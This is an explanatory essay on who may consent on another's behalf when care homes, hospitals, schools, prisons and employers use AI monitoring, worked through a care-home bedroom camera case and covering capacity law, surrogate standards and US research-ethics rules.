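# Consent by proxy when institutions use AI on residents, patients, students, prisoners and employees

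## What does it mean to consent for someone else, and where does AI raise the question?

Consent by proxy means giving or refusing consent on another person's behalf. Medicine has long relied on it, as when parents agree to a child's operation or a relative or appointed agent decides for an adult who cannot. Care homes, hospitals, schools, prisons and employers now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to watch, record, score or advise on the people who depend on them. Consent to these systems often comes from someone other than the person affected, such as a daughter, a parent, or a works council (a body that represents employees to management in many European firms). Sometimes only the institution agrees, by signing a contract with the company that sells the system.

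Such systems are already in use. The British Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) describes sensors that track residents' movement, sound, breathing and gait and alert staff to problems. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) collected concerns from English councils and technology suppliers that summer, and consent was the most prominent. The ranking means little, since the largest meeting it drew on, with 54 people, had consent as its assigned topic. More importantly, contributors doubted that consent means much when people rely on the service or do not know what the AI is doing.

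### A camera in a shared bedroom

Suppose a care home installs a camera in a bedroom that two women share. When software analysing the video detects a fall, it alerts the staff and saves a clip. The home is the deployer, the institution that uses the system on people. The vendor, the company that supplied the system, would like copies of the clips to improve its software. One of the women has dementia. Some years ago she signed a power of attorney, a document naming her daughter to make decisions for her if she became unable to.

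The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* describes AI cameras in six Californian homes for people with dementia. The cameras were placed in bedrooms, never bathrooms, and only where both the residents and their families had consented.

Six parties might say yes to the camera.

| Who says yes | What the yes can cover | Where it stops |
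|---|---|---|
| The resident | Her own monitoring, if she has capacity for this decision | The other bed |
| The daughter | Her mother's monitoring, if her mother lacks capacity and the document covers care | Anything the document leaves out |
| The roommate | Her own monitoring | The resident with dementia |
| The manager | Buying the camera and admitting the vendor | Either woman's consent |
| The resident council | Residents' general view of cameras in the home | A particular woman's bedroom |
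| The regulator | Whether the home meets the rules | Agreeing on anyone's behalf |

English law presumes that an adult has capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision at the time it must be made. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental capacity for care providers*, explain that capacity is specific to each decision, so a care home resident who can no longer manage her bank account may still be able to decide about a camera over her bed. Despite the presumption of capacity, the home must assess hers if it has good reason to doubt it.

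In England, a daughter cannot consent for her mother simply because they are related. Care homes should usually ask families for their views, according to the Social Care Institute for Excellence, but only an attorney or a court-appointed deputy can consent for an adult who lacks capacity. A power of attorney over money gives no authority over health and welfare. Even a daughter with the right authority must decide by a legal standard, such as her mother's best interests.

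The daughter's consent is also not a reliable guide to what her mother would say. A report to the board of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the English care regulator, cited research in which 90% of families supported cameras but fewer than half of residents did, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Care watchdog board to consider final report on use of surveillance*. Nina Kohn, a professor of elder law, says in The Star's *In senior homes, AI technology is sensing falls before they happen* (2025) that it is often relatives who promote fall detectors, and that a resident may feel pressure to agree.

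The Californian cameras could view an entire room from an upper corner. In a shared room, that view included the second bed, so the roommate was affected too.

A care home's manager, or the company above the manager, usually decides before residents or anyone acting for them. LaingBuisson News' *Cinnamon Care Collection rolls out AI-powered technology across homes* (2026) reports one operator's decision to install AI monitoring in every home it runs, using infrared sensors and no cameras. A purchase on that scale settles which monitoring is available, whatever each resident later says about her own room. In the contract, an operator may even promise the vendor that residents have consented.

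The regulator, CQC, sets limits and inspects. When a care home puts cameras in private rooms, CQC looks for documented consent that is regularly reviewed and a clear statement that nobody will lose out by refusing. If a resident lacks capacity, it looks for a recorded best-interests decision.

### What makes a yes valid

*Informed Consent*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, lists five elements of consent: disclosure, understanding, capacity, voluntariness and the act of agreement. For the camera, this means that someone tells the resident what the device does, she understands the explanation, she is able to weigh the decision, and she could refuse without getting worse care. She then agrees aloud, in writing or in some other way.

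According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act "under a certain description". This raises more problems for AI than for an ordinary camera. At the Bristal, a Manhattan residence where people can opt in to AI fall detection, the motion sensor also tracks gait and posture, and mattress sensors measure heart rate and breathing. Designated staff receive a daily report of significant changes, such as a four-centimetre loss of stride length, an example given by an executive at the vendor. A resident could sincerely agree to "fall detection" without having any of this in mind.

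Software can also change after someone has consented to it. Ruck Keene and colleagues discuss a bedroom door alarm that is switched off and that nobody plans to use. They write that it calls for no capacity assessment, because there is no decision to make until someone proposes to use it. By the same reasoning, switching on a new function in a camera already on the wall ought to count as a new decision.

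The element of consent most likely to be missing differs between the five groups. Care-home residents may lack the capacity to decide. Schoolchildren may have that capacity but lack legal competence. A sixteen-year-old may understand an AI tutor better than either parent does, but for many purposes the sixteen-year-old's consent is still not legally sufficient on its own.

Hospital patients more often lack information, because they don't see the software that scores their scans or charts. How much a hospital must tell them depends on which legal standard applies. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what doctors customarily disclose, which could be nothing for a new tool. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely moved away from it. A reasonable-person standard requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and an individual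 standard requires them to disclose what the particular patient would, even if that patient's values are unusual.

Prisoners and employees may fully understand what is being asked of them and still be unable to refuse. Employees differ from the other groups because a warehouse does not serve its pickers in the way a hospital serves its patients. But pickers depend on the warehouse for their wages, and that is enough to make refusing hard.

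Philosophers disagree about how much pressure makes consent invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a doctor who asks a patient to join the doctor's own study. If the patient reasonably fears worse care after refusing, the norm is to treat the consent as invalid. Many would say the same even if the doctor did nothing to cause the fear, because the imbalance of power still makes it reasonable. But the lack of a decent alternative cannot make consent invalid by itself, or a very sick person could never consent to the one unpleasant drug that would save her life. The philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer argue that validity depends on whether the offer itself unfairly takes options away.

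Asking whether a proposal removes an option the person had before works fairly well as a test for AI in institutions. Telling a worker to accept monitoring or lose their job removes such an option, but offering a resident a bedroom camera does not if the resident can refuse it and keep the same night checks. The CQC's insistence that residents lose nothing by refusing is much the same test.

Most people in these groups, apart from children, are competent adults, so a proxy is often the wrong remedy. A prisoner who cannot safely refuse gains nothing when a relative consents for him, and a patient who has never heard of the software needs to be told about it. A union may be an exception if it has the power to refuse that its members lack individually.

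### Assent, permission, gatekeeping and notice

Institutions often call other kinds of agreement consent. Assent is agreement by a person who cannot give legally valid consent, and dissent is that person's objection. The resident with dementia assents if she tells a carer that she likes the camera, and dissents if she hangs a cardigan over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a refusal of a bodily intervention often counts even when the person lacks the capacity to consent to it. A camera does not touch the body, so the point applies only in part, but a home that removes the cardigan should still explain why.

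British law has recently blurred the line between assent and consent. Under a 2014 ruling known as *Cheshire West*, a person who lacked capacity to decide on her care and living arrangements could not validly consent to her own confinement, according to the government page *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*. The Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* in June 2026. Capacity and "valid consent" are now separate questions, and someone who lacks capacity may still understand and agree to where she lives, according to *UK Supreme Court on Deprivation Of Liberty* (2026), a summary by the barristers' chambers 4PB. Three charities that intervened in the case called the judgment "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", Local Government Lawyer reports in *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The judgment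 is about deprivation of liberty and does not decide who may agree to a camera, but a care home might find it convenient to treat a resident's contentment as consent.

Parental permission is a parent's exercise of authority over a child. The child's own agreement, if sought, is called assent. A gatekeeper, such as a head teacher or care-home manager, controls a project's access to a group. The project can't go ahead without the gatekeeper's approval, but that approval doesn't count as consent for anyone in the group.

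Notice means telling people that a system is in use, without asking their permission. Michael (2026), in *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used*, reports an Irish notice requirement under which services must also give their reasons and review the technology they already have. In England, CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service* tells homes to inform everyone affected by open surveillance, in conversation or with clear signs, and adds that they may also need consent in some circumstances. SSSC's *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) tells Scottish care workers to inform people when AI helps with work tasks and to get consent when it plays a part in the care those people receive. That rule is hard to apply to the bedroom camera, because its alert is part of care, but if the same software then drafts the incident report, that is a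 work task.

### Four permissions

Even valid consent from the right person may cover less than the institution wants. A single signed form can appear to grant four permissions the institution may want: to use the AI system on a person, to collect data about her, to reuse that data for another purpose (such as training the vendor's models), and to have her give up legal remedies.

Monitoring does not have to involve recording. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review covering hospitals and aged care, found that a lack of any recording capability was one of the features that eased privacy concerns in hospitals. Recording can also happen without monitoring, as in *Caldwell & Beling Ltd (22 014 846)*, a 2023 decision by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman that did not involve AI. One night in December 2022, a resident of an English care home fell against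 her bed rails and got back into bed without the staff knowing. The hospital later found several rib fractures and a punctured lung. A week after the fall, the home discovered that a camera in her room had recorded it. Nobody had consented to the recording, and the home had not known that the system was running. The ombudsman did not fault the staff for missing the fall but found the recording wrong. The camera intruded on the resident's privacy without making her safer, because nobody was monitoring it.

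English regulation makes the same distinction. CQC treats safety monitoring as part of a person's care, while the recordings count as information about her and fall under the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator. Some products give residents some choice in how they are monitored. One system in Health Innovation Network's *Exploring the use of falls technology roundtable report* (2025) has optional cameras that run in a privacy mode or in full view, depending on what the resident has agreed to.

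Reuse often comes long after the conversation at the bedside. *Interactions during falls with environmental objects* uses video from two Canadian care homes between 2007 and 2020. On admission, every resident or proxy gave the home permission to film common areas for safety. The homes then shared footage of falls with university researchers as secondary data, under a protocol that two ethics boards had approved. The separate written consent that the study describes covered access to health records and came from a subset of residents or their proxies. So it was the ethics boards that considered the research use of the footage. If the vendor in the bedroom example uses the clips to train its software, there may be no ethics board to review that use.

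A relative who agrees to a camera is unlikely to be thinking about giving up legal remedies. Charles Logan, a Californian in his seventies, had named his nephew as his health-care agent. When Logan broke a femur and entered a nursing facility, the nephew signed the admission agreement and a separate, optional agreement to send any dispute to private arbitration instead of court. Logan later sued over his care, alleging neglect that led to a second fall and pressure ulcers, and the facility's owners tried to hold him to the arbitration agreement.

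The California Supreme Court ruled against them in *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC*. Justice Jenkins (2024) wrote for the court that the agent's power to make "health care decisions" covered who provides care and what they may do to the patient's body, but not waiving access to the courts. Several lower courts in the state had decided the other way. The ruling applies only to separate, optional agreements of this kind.

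The daughter in the camera example could easily be asked for the same two signatures. With the right power of attorney, she may be able to agree to the monitoring. If she also signs an optional arbitration agreement that the home gives her with the camera form, a California court would probably not hold her mother to it, and a jury could see the clip of the fall.

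## What gives one person the authority to say yes for another?

The daughter in the camera example can sign for her mother because her mother once chose her. Many people who sign for someone else were never chosen by that person, and get their authority from being a parent, from a court order, from being the nearest relative on a list in a statute or, in a few cases, from winning an election.

| Source of authority | What it covers | How it ends |
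|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the person | What her document grants, usually only while she lacks capacity | She revokes it, regains capacity or dies |
| Parenthood | Most decisions about a child, fewer as the child matures | The child reaches adulthood, or a court steps in |
| Court order | What the court grants, from a single decision to nearly everything | The court discharges the guardian, or the order runs out |
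| Statutory default | Health care, if no agent or guardian is available | The person regains capacity, or someone with a better claim appears |
| Election | Terms that a whole group shares | The term runs out, or the voters choose someone else |

Appointment has the strongest moral basis of the five. Dan Brock's *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* (1996) compares a health-care power of attorney to a will, because in both a person uses authority she already has by passing it to someone else. In some places, appointing an agent takes little mental capacity. Under the Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since January 2026, a person making a health-care decision must understand its consequences, including the main risks and benefits. To appoint an agent, she need only recognise that person and understand the general nature of their relationship.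 So a woman who can no longer judge the risks and benefits of a camera in her bedroom may still be able to appoint someone to make that decision for her.

Whether her agent can then agree to the camera depends partly on how the law defines health care. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), the model for Utah's law, includes a service to "monitor" an illness, injury or condition. That easily covers a fall sensor for a resident who keeps falling, but not sending clips to the vendor to train its software.

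Parents can decide for their children without being appointed, because children can't yet decide for themselves and someone has to look after them. That authority ends when the reason for it does. Appel (2024), in *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making*, notes that American law ends it at eighteen or nineteen, although in practice doctors give minors more say as they get older and when the stakes are lower. The cut-off can surprise families. In England, a mother no longer has automatic authority to decide for her severely disabled son once he is nineteen.

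A relative could ask a court to appoint her to decide for a resident. Brock points out that a court-appointed proxy's authority rests on the legal process, which provides no reason to prefer a relative to a stranger and no standard for deciding. In Utah, the care home can also ask a court to find that a resident lacks capacity. The court must appoint a lawyer for the resident if she has none, and it needs clear and convincing evidence to make that finding.

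Statutes that name a default surrogate let families avoid going to court. By 2023 all but four American states had such a statute, according to Appel. New York's list, which is fairly typical, starts with a guardian, followed by a spouse or domestic partner, an adult child, a parent, a sibling and finally a close friend. Under the Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), a default surrogate may act only if no agent or guardian is available. If three children split two to one over the camera, states that follow the uniform act go with the majority, seven other states require consensus, and one lets the doctor pick the child who seems best qualified.

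Brock gives several reasons for letting relatives decide for someone. They usually know the person best and care most about her, they are the people most affected after her, and families make decisions together as a unit. These reasons can conflict. Suppose a daughter decides for her mother, who lives in a care home, and loses sleep after every late-night call from the home. If she decides because she knows her mother, her lost sleep should count only as far as her mother would have cared about it, but if she decides because the outcome affects her, it should count in its own right.

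In *Consent for others*, Wrigley doubts that relatives who have not been appointed as proxies give consent at all. In his view, they advise on what the patient wanted, and they have a legal role because someone must decide. An elected body such as a works council is even further removed from the individual. It can settle terms for everyone, but few of its voters have told it what they want in private spaces such as their bedrooms.

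### What she would have chosen, and what is best for her

A proxy with authority still needs a standard to decide by. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's influential *Deciding for Others* (1989) ranks three. The proxy first follows any valid advance directive (instructions the person left while she had capacity) that covers the choice. If there is none, the proxy uses substituted judgment and chooses what the person would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the proxy chooses what is in her best interests overall.

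Under substituted judgment, in Buchanan and Brock's version quoted by Appel, the proxy chooses as the patient would if she were competent and knew the facts about her condition, including that she is now incompetent. So a daughter deciding about bedroom cameras for her mother should imagine her mother lucid for ten minutes and told that she falls at night and forgets to ring the bell. It would be an easy mistake to ask instead what her mother would have said at sixty and in good health.

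The two standards can lead to opposite decisions about the camera. Suppose the mother used to keep her bedroom door shut even to her family and once said she would rather fall than have people watch her. She now falls most weeks and doesn't notice the camera. Under substituted judgment, the daughter should probably refuse it. Under the best interests standard, in its usual generic form based on safety, comfort and freedom from pain, she should accept it. The decisions are reversed if the mother loved gadgets and always told her daughter to do whatever kept her safe, but now can't sleep because she believes a stranger is watching her.

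The gap narrows if the proxy interprets best interests more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* points out that what is best for a person depends largely on what she values, so the standard need not be the same for everyone. Under English law, whoever decides must act in the person's best interests, and in judging those must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The private woman's remark would count in England, though it wouldn't settle the matter.

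Scholars disagree about whether a daughter who is asked to consent to a camera in her mother's room is bound by her mother's earlier wishes. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin separates experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether the things a person cares about come true. A camera the mother never notices doesn't affect her experience. But if privacy was one of her critical interests, the camera still goes against it, just as letting a dead sailor's boat rot goes against what he cared about. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made today can only affect the present and the future, so the daughter should choose for her mother as she is now.

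Agnieszka Jaworska, another philosopher, takes a middle position. On her view, a person with dementia who still values something keeps her authority on that point, even if she is too confused to act on it. Whether the mother still shuts the bathroom door would then matter a great deal, because it may show that she still values her privacy. This is probably the most usable of the three views for a care home, since the staff can see whether she shuts the door.

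### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgment needs a proxy who can tell what the person would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that compared patients' choices in hypothetical situations with their surrogates' predictions. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time; random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no difference.

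Later work has found broadly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement between surrogates and patients ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Some of the studies it covers link conversation to better accuracy. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs by Sulmasy, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. However, *I Wish I Knew*, on older adults and their partners, concludes that neither formal planning nor informal talk easily improves a surrogate's accuracy.

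People seem to start from their own preferences when they decide for someone else. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions and then predict their partners' decisions. Most of the predictions resembled their own choices. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Many surrogates may not even be attempting substituted judgment. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to their preferences.

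A surrogate's poor accuracy in predicting a patient's wishes doesn't show that someone else should decide. Appel reports that agents match patients' preferences more often than the patients' own physicians do. Software might eventually be more accurate than both. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that would predict what an incapacitated patient wants. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a common view was that the surrogate should still make the decision.

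All of this evidence concerns medical treatment, mostly at the end of life, so applying it to AI monitoring takes some guesswork. Surrogates may well find it harder to predict what someone would want in the case of monitoring. Families rarely discuss even resuscitation. In a study by Seckler and colleagues, which Appel cites, only 16% of patients had talked about it with the person who would decide for them. Hardly anyone has asked a parent about software that analyzes how she walks. A bedroom camera is also less extreme than the scenarios in which surrogates predict best.

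A daughter has an advantage in deciding about cameras rather than a ventilator, because she has seen her mother's habits of privacy for decades and has never seen her on a ventilator. But families in the research cited to the CQC's board were much keener on cameras than residents were. If proxies project their own views, they are therefore likely to err towards saying yes, so a daughter has good reason to distrust a quick yes.

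### The case against deciding for people at all

If proxies are wrong this often, perhaps the person would do better with a helper than with a substitute. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, supports this approach. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. Legal capacity here means the standing to make decisions the law recognises, which is different from being good at making them.

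In its General Comment 1 of 2014, the committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concluded that states must replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making. This means abolishing any system that lets someone else decide by the person's objective best interests. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the decision should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. The committee's main argument is that testing mental ability treats people unequally, because many people decide badly but the tests take decisions away mostly from people with disabilities.

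For the bedroom camera, support could mean showing the mother a clip of the kind it saves, letting her try it for a week, and asking her again with the camera switched off. That seems clearly better than asking the daughter first. Some residents whom a home would have assumed couldn't decide might have a firm view.

Critics reply that support doesn't work for everyone. It can't get a decision about a camera from a woman in the last stage of dementia, and "best interpretation" then looks much like substituted judgment. Her will and her preferences can also conflict, as when a lifelong private person now begs someone to watch over her, and the committee's formula gives no rule for which should prevail. Critics add that a forceful supporter can steer a decision without the duties that bind a proxy. Canada ratified the convention with a reservation that lets it keep substitute decision-making,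 with safeguards, and Australia declared that it reads the convention as allowing the practice as a last resort.

Utah's law meets the UN committee's standard only in part. A person has capacity if she can understand a decision and communicate it with help from someone she chooses. If a clinician finds that she lacks capacity, she can object aloud, in writing or by any act that makes her objection clear. She then keeps the decision unless a court or a second clinician confirms the finding or there is an emergency. Another provision on the same model, published by Justia, lets a person rule out a relative as her surrogate even if she no longer has the capacity to write a directive. The UN committee would still object because two clinicians can take the decision from her. For a camera, though, the right to object may matter more than this disagreement in theory, since hanging a cardigan over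 the lens could count as a clear objection.

### Can the care home be the proxy?

Both sides of that dispute assume that whoever helps or decides is on the person's side. A care home, hospital or school that signs on behalf of the people in it may not be. The argument that a deployer cannot be their proxy runs like this:

1. A proxy's yes can stand in for the person's only if the proxy decides for her sake, by substituted judgment or best interests.
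2. A deployer has its own reasons to want the system. It may need fewer night staff, pay less for insurance, or have a recording to show in court.
3. What the proxy has to decide is whether the deployer may use the system on her.
4. So a deployer that answers is giving itself permission, and its yes adds nothing to its decision to go ahead.

Health care law already limits who can consent for a patient. Utah bars a care home's owner, operator, employees and contractors from acting as a resident's agent unless they are related to the resident. This would presumably also bar a vendor that runs the home's cameras under contract. Appel notes that most American jurisdictions also exclude a patient's current medical providers, with a similar exception for relatives who step back from the patient's care.

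The second premise is weak, however. Brock argues that only a failure to give the person's needs due weight should disqualify a relative, not a conflict of interest alone. The daughter also benefits from the camera, because she worries less. If having a personal interest disqualified people, few families could supply a proxy.

The third premise separates the daughter from the home. She is answering someone else's request, and if she refuses, the home has to stop. When the home answers its own request, nobody is in a position to refuse. This would be true even if the home were a charity that made no money from the camera and wanted the best for its residents.

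The daughter might try to pass her authority to the care home manager by writing "whatever you think best" on the form. Wrigley identifies a dilemma for proxies in general. If a proxy's authority is weaker than the person's own, it is unclear why anyone must respect it. If it is just as strong, the proxy could appoint a further proxy whom the person never chose. The manager might become that further proxy, so the sensible course is to treat the daughter's note as a failure to decide.

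A trustee manages property for someone else and often takes a fee, so a person can have a financial interest and still be loyal. But trust law is strictest when a trustee wants to buy the trust's property for himself, a situation that resembles the camera. He generally needs permission from the trust document, the informed beneficiaries or a court. Without it, the beneficiaries can usually undo the sale even if the price was fair.

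Schools are a better challenge because they have long acted in place of parents. A teacher can confiscate a phone or keep a child in at lunch without ringing home, and such rules also make the teacher's day easier. But this authority lets the school act without consent to run the school day. It doesn't let the school speak for parents for every purpose, and whether the school can accept a software company's terms as their agent is a separate legal question.

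A deployer may instead appeal to hypothetical consent and say that any reasonable resident would agree to fall detection. This appeal is hard to dismiss outright because substituted judgment is also hypothetical consent. But the daughter judges what one particular woman would choose and may conclude that she would refuse, whereas the home frames a question about residents in general and answers it itself. Most residents who have capacity could also simply be asked. If the camera is so useful that no reasonable person would refuse it, that is a good reason to offer it, and perhaps even to use it without consent in an emergency, but it is not evidence that anyone agreed.

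The hardest cases are residents with no family, no agent and no guardian. Some American states, including North Carolina and Arizona, let the attending physician decide for such patients, and the physician may well work for the deployer. The law sometimes allows what the argument rules out because the alternative may be no treatment at all, but that reason is much weaker for a camera than for an operation. Florida and Virginia send non-urgent decisions of this kind through guardianship, and the decision to use a fall camera can nearly always wait until someone independent can make it.

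Public bodies such as prisons and state schools can also reply that an elected legislature authorised them to act, and Brock accepts that people have some moral obligation to respect arrangements that a democratic process sets up. This may justify monitoring people without their consent, but that is different from consenting for them. The argument also applies only to what the legislature decided. A statute that gives a prison general powers to keep order doesn't show that anyone in parliament considered software that scores prisoners' phone calls, and most convicted prisoners in Britain can't vote for members of parliament.

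## What do research-ethics rules demand for people in institutions?

Researchers used to recruit many of their subjects through institutions, which could volunteer the people in their care much as a deployer can now sign them up for software. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors at Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, deliberately infected newly admitted children with hepatitis. The parents had signed consent forms, but for a while the school had room for new children only in the hepatitis unit, so parents who refused the study also gave up their child's place at the school.

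In 1974, two years after the press exposed a government study that left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis, Congress created a national commission to work out principles for research on people. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services still publishes, cites the syphilis study alongside experiments on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps and earlier research on poor hospital patients that mostly benefited private patients. The commission warned researchers against choosing people in institutions simply because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

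The commission worked from three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Respect means letting people choose and protecting those who are less able to. The commission admitted that these duties conflict in a prison, because letting prisoners volunteer respects their choice but exposes them to pressure. Justice concerns who carries the burden of research. If a study is risky and offers no treatment, researchers should recruit less burdened people before those in institutions, unless the study is about a condition that people in the institution have.

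The commission said researchers should honour the objection of someone who can't consent, unless the study offers a therapy she can't get elsewhere. Her proxy should be the person most likely to understand her situation and act in her interest, and should have the chance to watch the study as it proceeds and withdraw her from it.

### The Common Rule

US regulators turned these principles into Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its general part is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies adopted the same text. The current version, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so a vendor that tests a camera with its own money may not be covered.

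Most studies can't start until an institutional review board approves them. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review. Officials of the institution may block a study that the board has approved, but they can't authorise one that it hasn't approved.

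The researcher then needs consent from each subject or from her "legally authorized representative", a person or body that the law allows to consent for her to the procedures in the study. If no law covers this, the representative is whoever the institution's policy accepts as a proxy outside research. This fallback is a weakness because it may let the institution decide who consents for its patients, although it doesn't let the institution itself consent for them.

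A research consent form cannot waive the subject's legal rights, or even appear to, so a researcher could not have included the arbitration agreement that Charles Logan's nephew signed. The form must state that refusing carries no penalty or loss of benefits, and that the subject can stop participating at any time.

A board can waive consent altogether, under section 46.116(f), if it finds that:

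1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
3. any identifiable information is needed in identifiable form, because the research could not practicably use anything else;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare; and
5. the subjects or their representatives will get relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

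The first condition is ambiguous for people in institutions. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations, but the Common Rule doesn't specify whose daily life. If staff already open a resident's door every two hours at night, a camera adds little compared with her own daily life. By that standard, the more an institution already intrudes on people, the easier it becomes to study them without asking. The separate rules for prisoners avoid this problem by using the daily lives of healthy people as the standard.

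Boards struggled to work out whether and how to use an earlier wording of the waiver criteria, according to SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary on research. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has since adopted five criteria matching the current ones for minimal-risk clinical investigations. These could also apply to a trial of fall-detection software that counts as a device.

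If researchers ask someone for broad consent to store and reuse her identifiable information and she refuses, no board can waive her consent to that storage or reuse. A second, looser kind of waiver covers studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve. To grant it, a board need only find that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. The board must still judge the risks reasonable, but they need not be minimal. A state study of software for allocating home-care hours might well qualify.

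### Prisoners decide for themselves, under supervision

Subpart C of the same regulations adds rules for prisoners in research that HHS conducts or funds. The rules appear in *Additional Protections Pertaining to Biomedical and Behavioral Research Involving Prisoners as Subjects*, from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees such research. Their stated reason is that imprisonment may keep a person from making a truly voluntary choice. Subpart C still leaves the decision to the prisoner rather than a proxy, and its rules are meant to make the conditions of that decision less coercive.

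At least one member of the review board must be a prisoner or a prisoner representative with suitable background and experience. Most of the board, not counting prisoner members, must have no association with the prison. Prisoners therefore have some say in the board's decisions but can't block them, since the other members can easily outvote one person. Subpart C also doesn't require that prisoners choose their representative.

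The board must also compare what participants would gain with what the prison normally provides, such as food, medical care, amenities and chances to earn money. It can't approve a study whose advantages are so large that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. An hour a day in a quiet room with a tablet could therefore be acceptable in a decent prison but not in a bleak one, where prisoners might take almost any risk to get it. Parole boards must ignore participation, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance. The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept.

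Even then, HHS will support only a few kinds of research:

- studies of the causes and effects of imprisonment and criminal behaviour, if they involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience;
- studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as imprisoned people, within the same limits;
- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis or addiction;
- research on practices that are intended, and reasonably likely, to improve the subject's health or well-being.

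A 2003 waiver adds a narrow category for epidemiology. The institution must send its proposal to OHRP, which independently decides whether the study fits.

A study of software that flags prisoners at risk of suicide might fit the last category on the list. If the researchers wanted a control group that might not benefit, HHS would first have to consult experts in penology, medicine and ethics and announce in the Federal Register that it intended to approve the study.

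### Children, parents and wards

Subpart D covers children in research that HHS conducts or funds. Researchers generally need a parent's permission and the child's assent, according to OHRP's *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research*. Assent must be affirmative, and "mere failure to object" does not count. A pupil who keeps quiet while a researcher switches on attention-tracking software has not assented.

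How many parents must agree depends on the risk and on who benefits. One parent's permission can be enough if the risk is minimal, or if it is greater but the study may directly benefit the child. If the risk is greater and only other people stand to benefit, both parents must agree, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or unavailable, or has no legal responsibility for the child. The risk in such a study must be no more than slightly above minimal, and the knowledge must be vitally important for understanding or treating the child's condition. A study that fits none of these categories goes to the health secretary, who must consult experts and invite public comment.

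The child's refusal isn't always final. A board may waive assent if the children are too young or too impaired to consult, or if the study offers an important health benefit that they can't get outside it. It may also waive parental permission where that is not a reasonable way to protect the children, as with neglected or abused children, but it must then substitute another form of protection.

The Common Rule exempts research in ordinary educational settings on normal educational practices, provided that the research is unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn the required material or the assessment of their teachers. This exemption covers most comparisons of teaching methods. It might also cover a comparison of two AI tutors if tutoring software now counts as a normal practice, in which case the federal rules would require neither permission nor assent.

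Section 46.409 covers wards, who are children with an institution or a state agency in place of a parent. Of the current rules, it comes closest to addressing the problem of a deployer that answers its own request for consent. The board must require an advocate for each ward in the study, in addition to the guardian. The advocate must agree to act in the child's best interests throughout the study and, apart from this role, must have no association with the research, the investigators or the organisation that acts as guardian. One advocate may serve several children.

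But section 46.409 applies only to research that carries more than minimal risk and no direct benefit to the child, and to studies that need the secretary's special approval. Wards can take part in such research only if it relates to their status as wards or takes place somewhere most of the children are not wards. If a children's home tested a sleep sensor that its board judged to pose minimal risk, section 46.409 would not require an advocate for any of the children.

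### The subpart that nursing-home residents never got

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW, later HHS) published a companion proposal to the prisoner rules on 17 November 1978, the day after those rules came out. *Proposed Regulations on Research Involving Those Institutionalized as Mentally Disabled* expressly included mentally disabled people living in nursing homes, some of whom it called "senile".

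HEW's proposal would have given a resident with dementia much more protection than she has now. No official serving in an institutional capacity could have acted as her legally authorised representative. If there was serious doubt about her ability to consent, the review board would have appointed a consent auditor, independent of the study and the home, to check how the researchers obtained consent. HEW was also considering requiring an auditor for every study, and allowing people the auditor found incapable of consenting to take part only if both their representative and an independent advocate agreed.

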